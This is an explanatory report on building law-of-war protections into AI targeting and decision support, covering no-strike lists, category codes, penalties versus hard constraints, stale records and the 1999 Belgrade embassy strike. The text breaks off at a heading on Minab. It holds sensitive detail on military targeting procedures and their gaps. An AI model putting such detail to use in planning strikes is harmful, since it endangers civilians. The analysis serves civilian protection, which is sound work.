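# Encoding protected categories as hard constraints in AI targeting and decision support

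## What is protected in war, and where AI enters targeting

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It shields certain people and objects from attack, including civilians, hospitals, schools, places of worship, aid workers, and wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting. These are called protected categories. Armed forces have long enforced these protections through training, maps, lists and legal advice. Some now use artificial intelligence to find, rank and describe targets, so someone has to build the protections into that software or around it. One way is to use a hard constraint, which blocks an action whatever its expected benefit. The alternative is to weigh harm to a protected category against the expected benefit, so that a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm.

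### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Most of the rules on attacks are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Protocol I), a treaty in force since 1978. The United States signed it but never ratified it. This matters less than it might seem, because parallel rules exist in customary law, which applies in both wars between states and civil wars, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its casebook.

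Distinction is the duty to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Article 52 sets two conditions for calling an object a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must bring a definite military advantage. Nature covers inherently military objects, such as a tank or an ammunition depot. Location covers ground whose position matters, such as a mountain pass. Use is how the object is used now, and purpose is how people intend to use it later. Anything that fails either condition is a civilian object. The advantage must exist "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a building can be a lawful target in March but not in June. An attacker who doubts whether a school, a house or a place of worship is serving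 the enemy's military action must presume that it is not.

Proportionality applies once a target has passed that test. Civilians are often near lawful targets, and Protocol I does not prohibit all incidental harm to them. Commanders may not launch an attack if they can expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". They must forecast both the harm and the advantage, and the treaty does not specify how to weigh one against the other.

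In software, distinction resembles a hard constraint, while proportionality resembles a trade-off that someone weighs. A system that lets a sufficiently valuable target justify aiming at a school full of children treats a question of distinction as one of proportionality.

Article 57 requires precautions in attack, the practical steps that make the other two duties possible. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective without special protection. They must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm and, where several objectives offer a similar military advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances rule it out. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or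 has special protection, so a check run only when a target is added to a list covers just part of the duty.

The main protected categories in Protocol I are these:

| Protected category | What it covers | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Everyone outside the armed forces and similar groups, except while taking a direct part in hostilities | 50, 51 |
| Wounded, sick and shipwrecked | Soldiers or civilians who need care or rescue and refrain from hostile acts | 8, 10 |
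| Medical units | Hospitals, blood transfusion centres, medical depots; fixed or mobile | 8, 12 |
| Medical and religious personnel | People who do only medical work; chaplains | 8, 15 |
| Aid workers | Relief personnel, who are normally civilians as well | 50, 71 |
| Schools, homes, places of worship | Civilian objects, with a presumption in their favour | 52 |
| Cultural heritage | Historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that form a people's heritage | 53 |
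| Food and water | Crops, livestock, drinking water installations, irrigation works | 54 |
| Dams, dykes, nuclear power stations | Works whose destruction could release dangerous forces | 56 |
| Civil defence | Rescue, firefighting, shelter management | 61, 62 |

The strength of these protections varies. Article 56 forbids attacking a dam, even one that is a military objective, if the attack may release the water and cause severe civilian losses, with only narrow exceptions. A school has the ordinary protection of a civilian object, plus the presumption of civilian use in case of doubt. A building can also lose its protection, for example when fighters use it for military purposes while it is still in civilian use.

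The categories also differ in how long a status lasts, which makes some much harder to encode than others. A dam stays in place for decades and can be marked on a map. A soldier who is wounded and stops fighting becomes protected at that moment, perhaps seconds before a weapon arrives, so no list can record the change in time.

### The targeting cycle

US forces follow a six-phase targeting cycle set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Military instructors still teach this cycle, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026). Staff may work on several phases at once.

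1. The commander sets objectives, priorities and guidance on what forces may attack.
2. Analysts develop targets. They study a system, such as the enemy's fuel supply, break it into components and build a file on individual candidates. Staff then vet and validate the candidates, nominate them and put them in order of priority.
3. Planners compare the available weapons and other capabilities with each target and work out which would produce the effect the commander wants.
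4. The commander decides, and assigns forces.
5. Units plan the mission in detail and carry it out.
6. Assessors judge what the strike did, and their findings feed the next round.

The protections apply at several points in targeting. A command keeps a no-strike list alongside its target lists. This is an approved list of the places, people and organisations it has characterised as civilian or noncombatant, and staff must check targets against it. Staff also carry out collateral damage estimation, a procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects near a target. In the school's syllabus, the lesson on this procedure comes between those on weapons and the one on the commander's decision. A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and civil affairs planners advise on protected sites.

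Some targets allow less time for this process than others. Deliberate targeting works from a list of known targets, which forces strike on a schedule or hold on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity that arise during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, and its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Analysts may study a command bunker for months, but a missile launcher that a drone spots on a road may be gone within an hour. The duty to verify applies to both, though much less verification is feasible in an hour than in a month.

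### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for the people who decide. An autonomous weapon, by the usual definition given in the reference entry *Warfare* (2026), is one that selects and engages targets without human intervention once somebody has activated it. The entry's plainest example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area.

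The entry also classifies weapons by the human's role. An in-the-loop weapon does nothing until a person acts. An on-the-loop weapon does some things by itself while a person can intervene, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no one after activation. The last two differ in degree, since a person can usually switch the sentry gun off.

A decision support system does not fire weapons, so formally a human still chooses every strike. But in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the international law scholars Taylor Kate Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey argue that such software speeds up decisions, increases their number and filters the information people see, until people mostly ratify its output. Even where officers still question the output, the filtering matters for protected categories, because they cannot consider a clinic that the software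 never shows them.

### What Maven does, and how widely

The best-documented decision support system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US Department of Defense. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 with software for sorting drone footage. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The report draws partly on public demonstrations and Palantir's documents, so it is better evidence of what the software can do than of how staff used it in any particular strike.

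Maven first gathers intelligence from satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports onto one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything that may be a target, and analysts check the labels.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how, during target development, commanders can have the system generate lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the entries by strategic importance. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answer analysts' questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used for this work, and Woodcock and Dorsey report that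 xAI's Grok is now part of Maven too. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and told Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their work for the department. The model inside Maven can therefore be replaced while the rest of the system stays, and any protection that exists only in that model's training would be lost.

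Once a target is chosen, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could reach it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one and can order the strike from the same screen. Afterwards the user watches the effects through surveillance feeds. The system can also process damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said all this once took eight or nine separate systems.

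How Maven handles protected places is harder to find out. CSIS reports that the interface shows where civilian populations are. Palantir's documentation lists six baseline capabilities, including target management, computer-vision detections and generative AI. None is named as a check on protected places, but the list is not exhaustive, and such a check may well be part of target management.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports, citing Stanley, that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with target detections already marked.

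By 2026 Maven was in use at every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function. In March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, a status that brings steadier funding (DefenseScoop, 2026). A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Not all of them work on targets, since the Pentagon is extending Maven to logistics, readiness and budgeting. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, after counting about 5,500 Marines who used it in a single month that summer (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

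The war that the United States began against Iran on February 28, 2026 gives a better measure of Maven's use in targeting. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours. Figures for the first 96 hours differ. Terrill reports that officials credited Maven with more than 2,000 targets, while Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in all, 2,000 of them generated by Grok. The smaller figure may include only targets that the software helped to identify. Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets over the first 38 days, which is roughly the White House's count for the entire campaign in that period. That averages about one target every four minutes.

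### Three ways to enforce a protection, and what changed conditions do to them

Training data exclusion means leaving protected categories, or material about attacking them, out of what a model learns from. The hope is that a model with no examples of hospitals as targets will not propose attacking one.

A runtime rule layer is a separate check that can block a model's proposal or send it back while the system is in use. For example, it might compare every proposed target's coordinates with the no-strike list and block any match.

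In human review, a person with authority to reject a proposed target examines it. A reviewer who has enough time can use knowledge that neither the model nor the rules contain.

All three can fail under distribution shift, which occurs when the conditions in which a system is used differ from those in which it was built or tested. For example, engineers might train a detector on satellite images of army barracks with long, low blocks around a yard, behind a wall. In testing, the detector labels one such barracks correctly. If the army then moves out and a clinic moves in, the detector may still label the site a barracks.

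Some shifts change the image itself. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated guide from a group that tracks civilian harm, warns that image-recognition networks struggle with unfamiliar contexts and lighting. The clinic is a harder case because almost nothing visible from above has changed. The detector still returns "barracks", as confidently as it did in testing. The clinic is not on the no-strike list until somebody adds it, and the target file also says "barracks". The evidence of the change is on the ground, in the patients at the gate and the sign on the wall, and in other people's files, such as a health ministry's register. The girls' school in Minab, Iran, which a US missile hit on the first day of the war, had once been part of a military base.

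## Turning a legal protection into a rule a machine can check

Software can check whether a point lies inside an outline on a map, whether a five-digit code appears in a table, and whether an officer with the right authority has approved a change. It cannot directly check whether a building makes an effective contribution to military action. Turning a legal protection into a rule means replacing legal questions like that one with checks that software can perform, and each replacement loses part of the legal question's meaning.

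The most detailed public example is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), CJCSI 3160.01B. This instruction, which is no longer in force, sets out how US commands build no-strike lists and estimate harm to civilians. Version C followed in April 2018, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2021), and version D in 2021. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites version E, dated 31 July 2024. Little is public about what changed, but the Pentagon told the trade newspaper Defense Daily that version C, which is classified, dropped the fixed cut-off values for expected civilian deaths. The school still teaches the no-strike process and five levels of damage estimation, so the 2015 framework seems to have survived, though individual codes and procedures may have changed.

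### Codes, identifiers and outlines

US analysts keep records of foreign facilities in a national intelligence database, the Modernized Integrated Database. Each record has a functional category code, a five-digit number that identifies the facility's function. A hospital is 43410, a clinic 43420, a blood bank 43450, a mosque 77612 and a civilian refugee camp 75300. The codes are hierarchical. Every code that begins with 434 is for a medical facility, so a single query on that prefix retrieves them all.

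The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort these facilities into two tiers by sensitivity:

| Tier | What it covers | Sample codes |
|---|---|---|
| Category I (most sensitive) | Medical facilities, civilian and military; nonmilitary schools and day care; religious, cultural and historical sites; embassies; international and aid organisations; refugee camps; prisons and prisoner-of-war camps; dams and dykes; plants that could release toxic material; sites that support astronauts | 43410 hospitals, 49610 grammar and high schools, 77621 museums, 43900 dams |
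| Category II (less sensitive) | Homes and hotels; markets, parks, stadiums and theatres; most power, water and transport services; police, fire and civil defence; banks; food processing and storage | 49720 apartment complexes, 77120 markets, 43600 fire stations, 58900 food storage |

The tiers do not follow Protocol I. The treaty lists homes alongside schools and places of worship in its presumption of civilian use, and it has separate articles on civil defence and food, yet homes, civil defence and food are all in Category II. An engineer who blocks only Category I would leave apartment buildings outside the rule.

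A command starts its no-strike list by querying the database for a core set of codes, then adds to it. The core set does not exactly match the tiers. It covers everything under code 431 (water supply), including Category II wells and pumping stations, but omits the Category I codes for astronaut facilities. Software therefore has to read the approved list, because it cannot reconstruct that list from the tiers.

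A code records what a place is, but a check also needs to know which place and where. Each list entry has an identification number, a suffix that separates facilities sharing a number, a name and coordinates. Analysts are also supposed to draw the facility's outline from its corner points. With those in hand, the simplest version of the rule is:

*Block a proposal at time t if the area it aims at overlaps the outline of any entry on the no-strike list at time t.*

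Checking aim points against a hospital's outline can block strikes that a check against its centre point would allow. On a campus 400 metres across, a check that blocks aim points within 100 metres of the recorded centre would pass a strike on a ward 150 metres away. The suffix also matters, because a clinic inside an army base can share the base's identification number. Software that matches on the number alone will either block the entire base or fail to tell the clinic from the barracks.

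This works for facilities. People, organisations and computer networks can also be no-strike entities, but the two tiers do not apply to them. Under the 2015 instruction, staff enter them by hand where needed, because the procedures for recording them were still immature.

### What a penalty allows and a constraint does not

Suppose that software ranks proposed targets by their estimated military value, *V*. Let *h* be 1 if a proposal aims at a no-strike entity and 0 if it does not. A weighted penalty subtracts some cost, λ, from every proposal that aims at a protected place:

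*Choose the proposal with the highest V − λh.*

A hard constraint removes those proposals before it ranks anything:

*Choose the proposal with the highest V among those where h = 0.*

Say the software has two candidates. One is a fuel depot with a value of 40. The other is a hospital where an enemy general is recovering from surgery, which the software values at 150. With a penalty of 100, the depot scores 40 and the hospital scores 50, so the hospital comes out on top. Under the hard constraint the hospital never enters the ranking, and the software picks the depot. (The 150 was a legal mistake to begin with, since a wounded general who has stopped fighting has protection too. The penalty lets that mistake through.)

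Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the hospital's score to −850, but a hospital valued at 1,100 would score 100 and again outrank the depot. With any finite penalty, a high enough estimated value overrides the protection, and the estimates most likely to be that high include ones that are badly wrong.

An infinite penalty has the same effect as a hard constraint when a place is certainly on the list, but penalties work poorly when the software has only a probability. If an image model gives a building a 20% chance of being a clinic, a penalty of 1,000 becomes an expected penalty of 200, and a target valued at 250 still scores 50. An infinite penalty multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so a model that never outputs exactly zero would block every building in the city. A usable constraint needs a threshold, such as "block if the chance of a protected use is 5% or more".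 Choosing that threshold is a judgment about risk, but people make it beforehand, and the threshold does not change with the value of the target.

The constraint covers only what an attacker aims at. If a hospital stands next to a lawful target, the 2015 instruction treats it as a collateral object, and the attack may still go ahead if it passes the proportionality test. Software built on this doctrine must apply the constraint to the target and separately estimate the harm to nearby objects.

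Compiling the no-strike list (NSL) also involves some weighing. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, even a Category I facility "may or may not be on the NSL", depending on dual use and on whether the military advantage outweighs legal and policy concerns. Read literally, this allows a command to weigh military advantage against the law, which the principle of distinction forbids. A more charitable reading is that it refers to places that have already lost their legal protection, where only policy concerns remain to be weighed. Under either reading, a command could leave a hospital off the list because of its value as a target, and software that enforced the list perfectly would also enforce that decision.

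### How an entry comes off the list

Protection depends on how people use a place, so a command needs some way to lift it. The instruction's normal procedure runs as follows:

1. The commander decides, on current intelligence, whether the entity has lost its protection.
2. Analysts add a second record with a "hostile" category code. The original no-strike code stays in the database beside it.
3. The command takes the entity off the no-strike list and puts it on a target list.
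4. The command documents the change with the date, time and reason.

Only the combatant commander, who runs US operations in a region, or that commander's designated representative may change an entry's status, unless higher authority designates someone else. The president and the secretary of defense can alter whole categories. Adding an entry is easier, because a command may list a place at risk before anyone has verified it. It makes sense for removal to be harder, since wrongly removing a place can get everyone inside killed, while wrongly adding one usually delays a strike.

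After step 2, the same hospital has both a protected code and a hostile one, so the check has to depend on step 3. A rule that blocks every protected code would keep blocking a strike that the commander has lawfully approved, while one that passes every hostile code would allow a strike before the command has taken the hospital off the list.

The procedure also favours the hostile label over time. If a place shows no sign of returning to its original function after 12 months, commands should work with analysts to delete the no-strike record, leaving only the military target. Analysts are meant to keep reviewing the deleted entity, but if a hospital reopens in month 14, software may find no record of it as a hospital.

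The instruction adds a step for hospitals, quoting Article 21 of the First Geneva Convention. Under that article, a hospital may lose its protection only after "due warning", with a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases, and only if the warning goes unheeded. Software can check most of this by requiring a logged warning, a deadline that has passed, and evidence of military use dated after the deadline. It cannot judge whether the time limit was reasonable, for example whether two hours was enough to move 300 patients.

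Troops may engage an entity that is still on the no-strike list in two cases. The first is when intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is time-sensitive. The second is when troops are in contact with the enemy and taking fire from the entity. The secretary of defense can restrict this authority in the rules of engagement for an operation. The exception for troops under fire is hard to dispute, since a platoon taking machine-gun fire from a school cannot wait for the list to be updated. The time-sensitive exception is broad because almost every target in dynamic targeting is time-sensitive. For those targets, the protection depends on whether intelligence "confirms" military use, a term the instruction does not define.

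A hard constraint for the no-strike list therefore has to allow a place's protection to be lifted. An authorised person makes that decision, based on evidence about how the enemy is using the place. A high target value is not a reason to lift the protection, though it could outweigh a penalty.

### Dual-use sites

A power station may supply both a city and an air defence network. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call such places dual-use entities and define them as valid military targets that also serve a civilian purpose. *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin) points out that international law has no such category; an object either is a military objective or is not. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) also holds that civilian infrastructure becomes a lawful target only if it meets both treaty conditions, effective contribution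 and definite advantage. A "dual-use" remark in a database should therefore never be enough to permit a strike, because it records that a place has two uses but not whether the military use satisfies the test.

The instruction complicates this by telling commanders to determine the "predominant function" of an entity. That is not the treaty's test, although it suits a database with one code per record. The Asser Institute's *Attacks against prohibited targets* gives the example of the Vemork plant in Norway during the Second World War. The plant mainly made hydrogen for fertiliser, with heavy water as a by-product. Germany needed the heavy water for its nuclear programme, so the plant was a military objective even though its production was predominantly civilian. A classifier that labelled Vemork by its main output would have wrongly treated it as a civilian object. A classifier could also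 wrongly label a depot as a military objective because it once held mostly military stores, even if it contributes nothing to the fighting today.

Lawyers disagree about how far military status extends. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from West Point's centre for the law of war, argues that continued civilian use does not keep an object civilian, and that an intended future military use can also count. The 2015 American instruction is broader than Protocol I in one respect, because it counts contributions to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability" and not only to military action. An oil field whose exports pay for an army might therefore meet the American test but not the treaty's. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog notes that some oil infrastructure can meet the treaty's definition in specific circumstances, but not all of it does. A programmer has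 to take a side, because the code must specify what happens when the system identifies an oil field.

Militaries also disagree about what harm to count when part of a building is in military use. In 2021 Israel struck the Jalaa building in Gaza, which housed media offices. According to the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks*, Israel's position was that Hamas's use of part of the building made the whole structure a military objective, so damage to the civilian offices did not enter the proportionality analysis. Some other militaries agree, but the ICRC does not. Under the American instruction, civilians inside the outline of a dual-use facility count as civilian casualties in the estimate, whatever the rules of engagement, but the instruction does not settle whether to count damage to civilian property.

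This is a reason for software to record the parts of a building separately, each with its own code, where intelligence allows it. If a ten-storey building has only one record, whoever fills it in has to settle the Jalaa dispute by choosing one code for the whole building.

### A building on no list

Most buildings in a war zone are on neither a no-strike list nor a target list. A system can treat a building as attackable unless it is on the no-strike list, or as protected unless someone shows that it is military.

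In an invented city of 20,000 buildings, 200 are in military use, 1,000 are schools, clinics and the like, and 18,800 are homes and shops. The city's no-strike list is good and includes 950 of the 1,000. A check that passes anything unlisted will pass 19,050 buildings, including the 50 missing schools and clinics and every home. The opposite default passes a building only if there is positive evidence of military use. If analysts have sound evidence for 150 of the 200 military buildings, the system passes those 150 and blocks the other 50, which are false alarms. Faulty evidence would still let some homes through, but a building would no longer pass just because it was missing from the list.

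US doctrine does not endorse the first default, "attackable unless listed". Besides checking the list, commands must positively identify each target, which means establishing what it is well enough to justify engaging it. But the two tasks are separate and often done by separate staff. A contractor who automates only the list check has built a system that treats anything unlisted as attackable, which is safe only as long as someone else identifies each target.

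The treaty favours the second default. Besides the presumption of civilian use in Article 52, Article 50 treats a person as a civilian if there is doubt. For years the United States rejected this. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, and raised the concern that one would increase the risk to civilians, presumably because an enemy could exploit it by hiding among them.

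The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023. Under the revised manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The presumption is a starting point for the commander's good-faith judgment, and a footnote cautions against misreading it. The Department of Defense said the revision clarified the law's requirements. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, called the changes significant but found that they created confusion about implementation.

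In another Lieber Institute post on the revision, a lawyer who used to advise US commanders on targeting criticizes the manual for not specifying how much certainty it takes to overcome the presumption, although some doubt is almost always present in targeting. A human adviser can work without a specified threshold, if uncomfortably, but a program needs an explicit standard, such as two independent sources from the past week that both point to military use. If the command does not set one, a programmer will, perhaps by choosing the default value of a confidence slider.

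The 2015 instruction already had a protective default in one case. A school, clinic or chapel on a military base must be assumed to host a protected function "unless confirmed otherwise". Analysts are to give the building its own outline and code, and planners must treat it as a collateral object when they attack the base. The assumption helps only after somebody has recognised the building as a school, because nothing triggers the rule while the database still lists it as part of the barracks.

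### A school, a military hospital and a surrendering soldier

According to the 2015 instruction, a school that the enemy uses to store weapons loses its protection and becomes a lawful target. The treaty also requires that destroying the school bring a definite military advantage at the time. Ten rifles in a basement may not meet that test, but a stock of rockets in daily use probably does. The rule should keep blocking attacks on the school until an authorised officer changes its status. That change should expire, because the enemy can remove the weapons overnight and the building may then be used as a school again. The instruction recommends periodic reviews but sets no expiry date. If pupils are still in class while the rockets are there, they still count in the proportionality assessment after the constraint on the building is lifted.

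An image classifier is likely to do badly on a military hospital, because the site has soldiers, army vehicles and perhaps armed guards at the gate. None of these ends the hospital's protection. The First Geneva Convention allows medical staff to carry arms to defend themselves and their patients, and allows sentries to guard the building. The category codes handle this case better, since 43410 covers both military and civilian hospitals. But the codes protect only nonmilitary schools, so they protect a nursery on a military base but not an officer academy there. To protect a hospital on a base, the software must match outlines and suffixes and must not let the base's status override that of a building inside it.

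No list can be updated fast enough to record that a soldier is surrendering or has just been wounded. Under Article 41 of Protocol I, nobody may attack someone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or too badly wounded to fight, provided that the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The protective default for unlisted buildings does not help either, because it presumes civilian status only in case of doubt, and the person may clearly be a soldier.

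A rule against attacking anyone who has surrendered is easy to state, but a machine can apply it only if it can recognize surrender. It has to detect raised hands, a dropped rifle or a white cloth in bad light, perhaps through smoke, and distinguish a soldier who is surrendering from one who is climbing a wall. A hard constraint gives no protection if the system cannot detect the condition that triggers it, however strictly the software enforces it.

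### Can anyone write the law down as rules?

Many military lawyers doubt that a legal protection can be turned into a rule a machine can check. They argue that the law of war requires a commander's good-faith judgment on all the circumstances, and that no finite set of conditions can anticipate the facts that determine, for example, what counts as a definite advantage or a reasonable warning.

The history of casualty cut-off values supports using them. On 7 October 2001 an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house in Kandahar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because the four people nearby might be civilians. Peter Gersten, who then ran the drone operations cell, was sure they were bodyguards, and told Defense Daily that the episode led US Central Command to set limits on expected civilian deaths in advance. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq the limit was 30. During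 much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets. Any strike expected to exceed the limit required approval from higher up.

In practice the number was often not binding. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and said Austin told him every time to do as he saw best. The Pentagon dropped the values in 2018 after finding them neither effective nor useful. Among critics of that decision, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that setting a number forces a conversation about civilian casualties that might not otherwise take place, and Chris Woods of Airwars said there was strong evidence that lower limits meant less harm to civilians.

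This is good evidence against reducing proportionality to a number, though much of it comes from one officer's memory. It is weaker evidence against a rule on hospitals. The cut-off values were never a hard constraint, since a phone call could raise them. They also set a number for proportionality, which is openly a matter of weighing, whereas a target is either on the no-strike list or not.

The better reply to the sceptics is to give the machine less to decide. A narrow core could have three conditions. No proposal may target a listed entity unless an authorised officer has changed its status or invoked one of the two exceptions. No hospital may come off the list unless a warning was logged and went unheeded. No proposal to strike an unlisted building may go forward while the field for evidence of military use is empty. People make the legal judgments, including what counts as "definite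 military advantage", and the software checks that the right person made them in the right order before the strike.

Requiring an entry in the evidence field is useful, but an officer in a hurry can meet the requirement with a poor reason. If the entry for a school reads "suspected storage, single source", the check passes because the field is filled. A command can tighten the rule by requiring a second source or a recent image, but it cannot write a condition that catches every bad reason.

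## Keeping the list of protected places up to date

Software that enforces a no-strike list perfectly will still allow a strike on a clinic that opened last month if nobody has added the clinic to the list. It will also allow a strike on a school if the only record of the building says "barracks". That record is stale because the soldiers moved out after an analyst wrote it.

### From nomination to the last check

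Under the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each regional command is responsible for the list for its region, and its commander should name one coordinator to manage it. An entry begins as a nomination from a military service, intelligence agency, ally or other government department, and commands can expect some of the information to come by fax, by phone or from a visitor. A full nomination gives the place's name, coordinates and outline, the number of people there and their working hours. Commands should also ask how long the occupants expect to stay, which is useful to a programmer because it suggests when to recheck the record.

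Nominations go to the analysts responsible for that type of facility, under the supervision of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service. One DIA division keeps the data on schools, embassies and places of worship, and the agency's medical intelligence centre keeps the data on hospitals. The analysts confirm that the category code is right. The DIA also looks for these known database errors:

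- coordinates for the centre of a city instead of the building
- several names or identification numbers for one place
- a name and a number that belong to different places
- a wrong category code or suffix

Any of these errors can make an automated check fail. If a hospital's record has the coordinates of the city centre, the software will protect the city centre and leave the hospital exposed. An analyst can find many of these errors by comparing records with each other and with a map, but to find a stale record, somebody has to look at the place again.

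Analysts cannot search everywhere at once, so where a target list exists, they use it to decide which areas to search first for protected places. Without a target list or a marked area of interest, they search by city size, from the national capital down to places of 20,000 people or fewer, which puts village clinics in the last group.

Whenever the no-strike list or a target list changes, the command has to check for places that appear on both. This check can miss a former barracks that now houses a school, because the building may still be on the target list as a barracks and have no entry on the no-strike list.

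Once the commander approves the no-strike list, the command distributes it, mainly through the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). Units and allies without MIDB access get it by email, web posting or message. Before any attack, staff must check the target against the latest version.

The weak point is the entries that nobody disputes. The coordinator should review the list often, but commands may limit these reviews to additions and deletions, reasoning that somebody has already verified the original entries. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means that an old entry may never be checked again. Target records have the same problem, according to a former senior defense official in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Once analysts have entered a building as a possible target, it might not be reviewed again until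 someone considers a strike.

### An age limit for pictures, but not for records

Under the instruction, commands should ensure before a strike that the imagery used for the collateral damage estimate is no more than 90 days old. The joint force commander, or a formally designated representative, may extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence gives no indication that nearby protected places have changed.

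According to a footnote, however, the requirement "does not imply intel-databasing or CDE graphic 'refresh' standards" (CDE is collateral damage estimation). A planner can therefore have a satellite picture from last week and a target record from 2012 and still comply.

The planner uses the picture to find out what stands near the target, while the identity of the target itself usually comes from the record. The 2015 revision reworded its first basic question on collateral damage to reflect that positive identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates the damage. That analyst may notice a playground in the yard of a supposed barracks and report it, but the procedure gives the main responsibility for identifying the building to someone else, who may be relying on the old record.

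The phrase "no indication of changes" in the 180-day waiver may mean that analysts looked for changes and found none, or that nobody looked. Software that applies the waiver should require a dated report from someone who checked, and should not treat an empty field as evidence that the place is unchanged.

### How fast a list goes wrong

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that military sites pass to civilian use at a steady rate of *r* a year, independently of one another, and never pass back. The chance that a site is still military *t* years after an analyst last checked it is e^(−rt). The share of records that are now wrong is therefore:

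*1 − e^(−rt)*

The table applies this to 1,000 records that were all correct at the last check. The 1% rate is only an illustration. The 20% rate represents a town in wartime, where clinics move after shelling and displaced families take over empty depots.

| Time since the last check | Wrong records at 1% a year | Wrong records at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2 or 3 | 48 |
| 180 days | 5 | 94 |
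| 1 year | 10 | 181 |
| 10 years | 95 | 865 |

If 1% of records go wrong each year, a list last checked ten years ago has almost 40 times as many errors as one checked 90 days ago. Even after 90 days, a list of 1,000 records has a just over 90% chance of containing at least one error. At the wartime rate, imagery that satisfies the 90-day rule can still miss dozens of changes.

The model is crude. An army that gives up a base may hand over several buildings at once, so conversions are not independent, and a base in a growing town is more likely to change than one in the desert. The model also leaves out schools that soldiers have taken over, which a stale no-strike list would wrongly protect. Most importantly, *t* has to start at the last check that could have found the change. An analyst who only confirms the coordinates gives the record a new review date but does not find out whether the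 building's use has changed.

The risk from outdated records is probably greatest on the opening day of a war. Planners can prepare the first strikes years ahead, and commanders then use many old records within hours.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* attributes the mistake to an outdated map, as many accounts do. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told the House intelligence committee that July about a longer chain of errors.

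The CIA had the correct street address for the arms agency but no coordinates, so an officer estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets. Soldiers use this kind of method to navigate on land, but it gives only an approximate location, and the officer mistakenly identified the embassy's location as the agency's.

The embassy had moved to that site in 1996. Tenet testified that several intelligence and military databases still listed it at its old address in another part of the city, even though American officials had visited the new building. The maps the officer used, including a US government map from 1997, did not show it at the new site either. When staff checked the target for protected places, they found no embassy. Tenet said that correct databases would have exposed the mistake, and admitted that their upkeep had suffered because the intelligence workforce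 was overstretched.

Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, had given the Chinese government a similar explanation in June. He said the database reviews had only compared the target's coordinates with information an analyst had entered for that same target. This check was circular, so it could not reveal that the original location was wrong. An intelligence officer came to doubt the target and phoned colleagues about it before the strike, but the mission went ahead.

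A limit on the age of target records would not have helped in this case, because the target file was new. The record for the embassy was out of date and still protected a building that the diplomats had left three years earlier.

### The school in Minab, 2026

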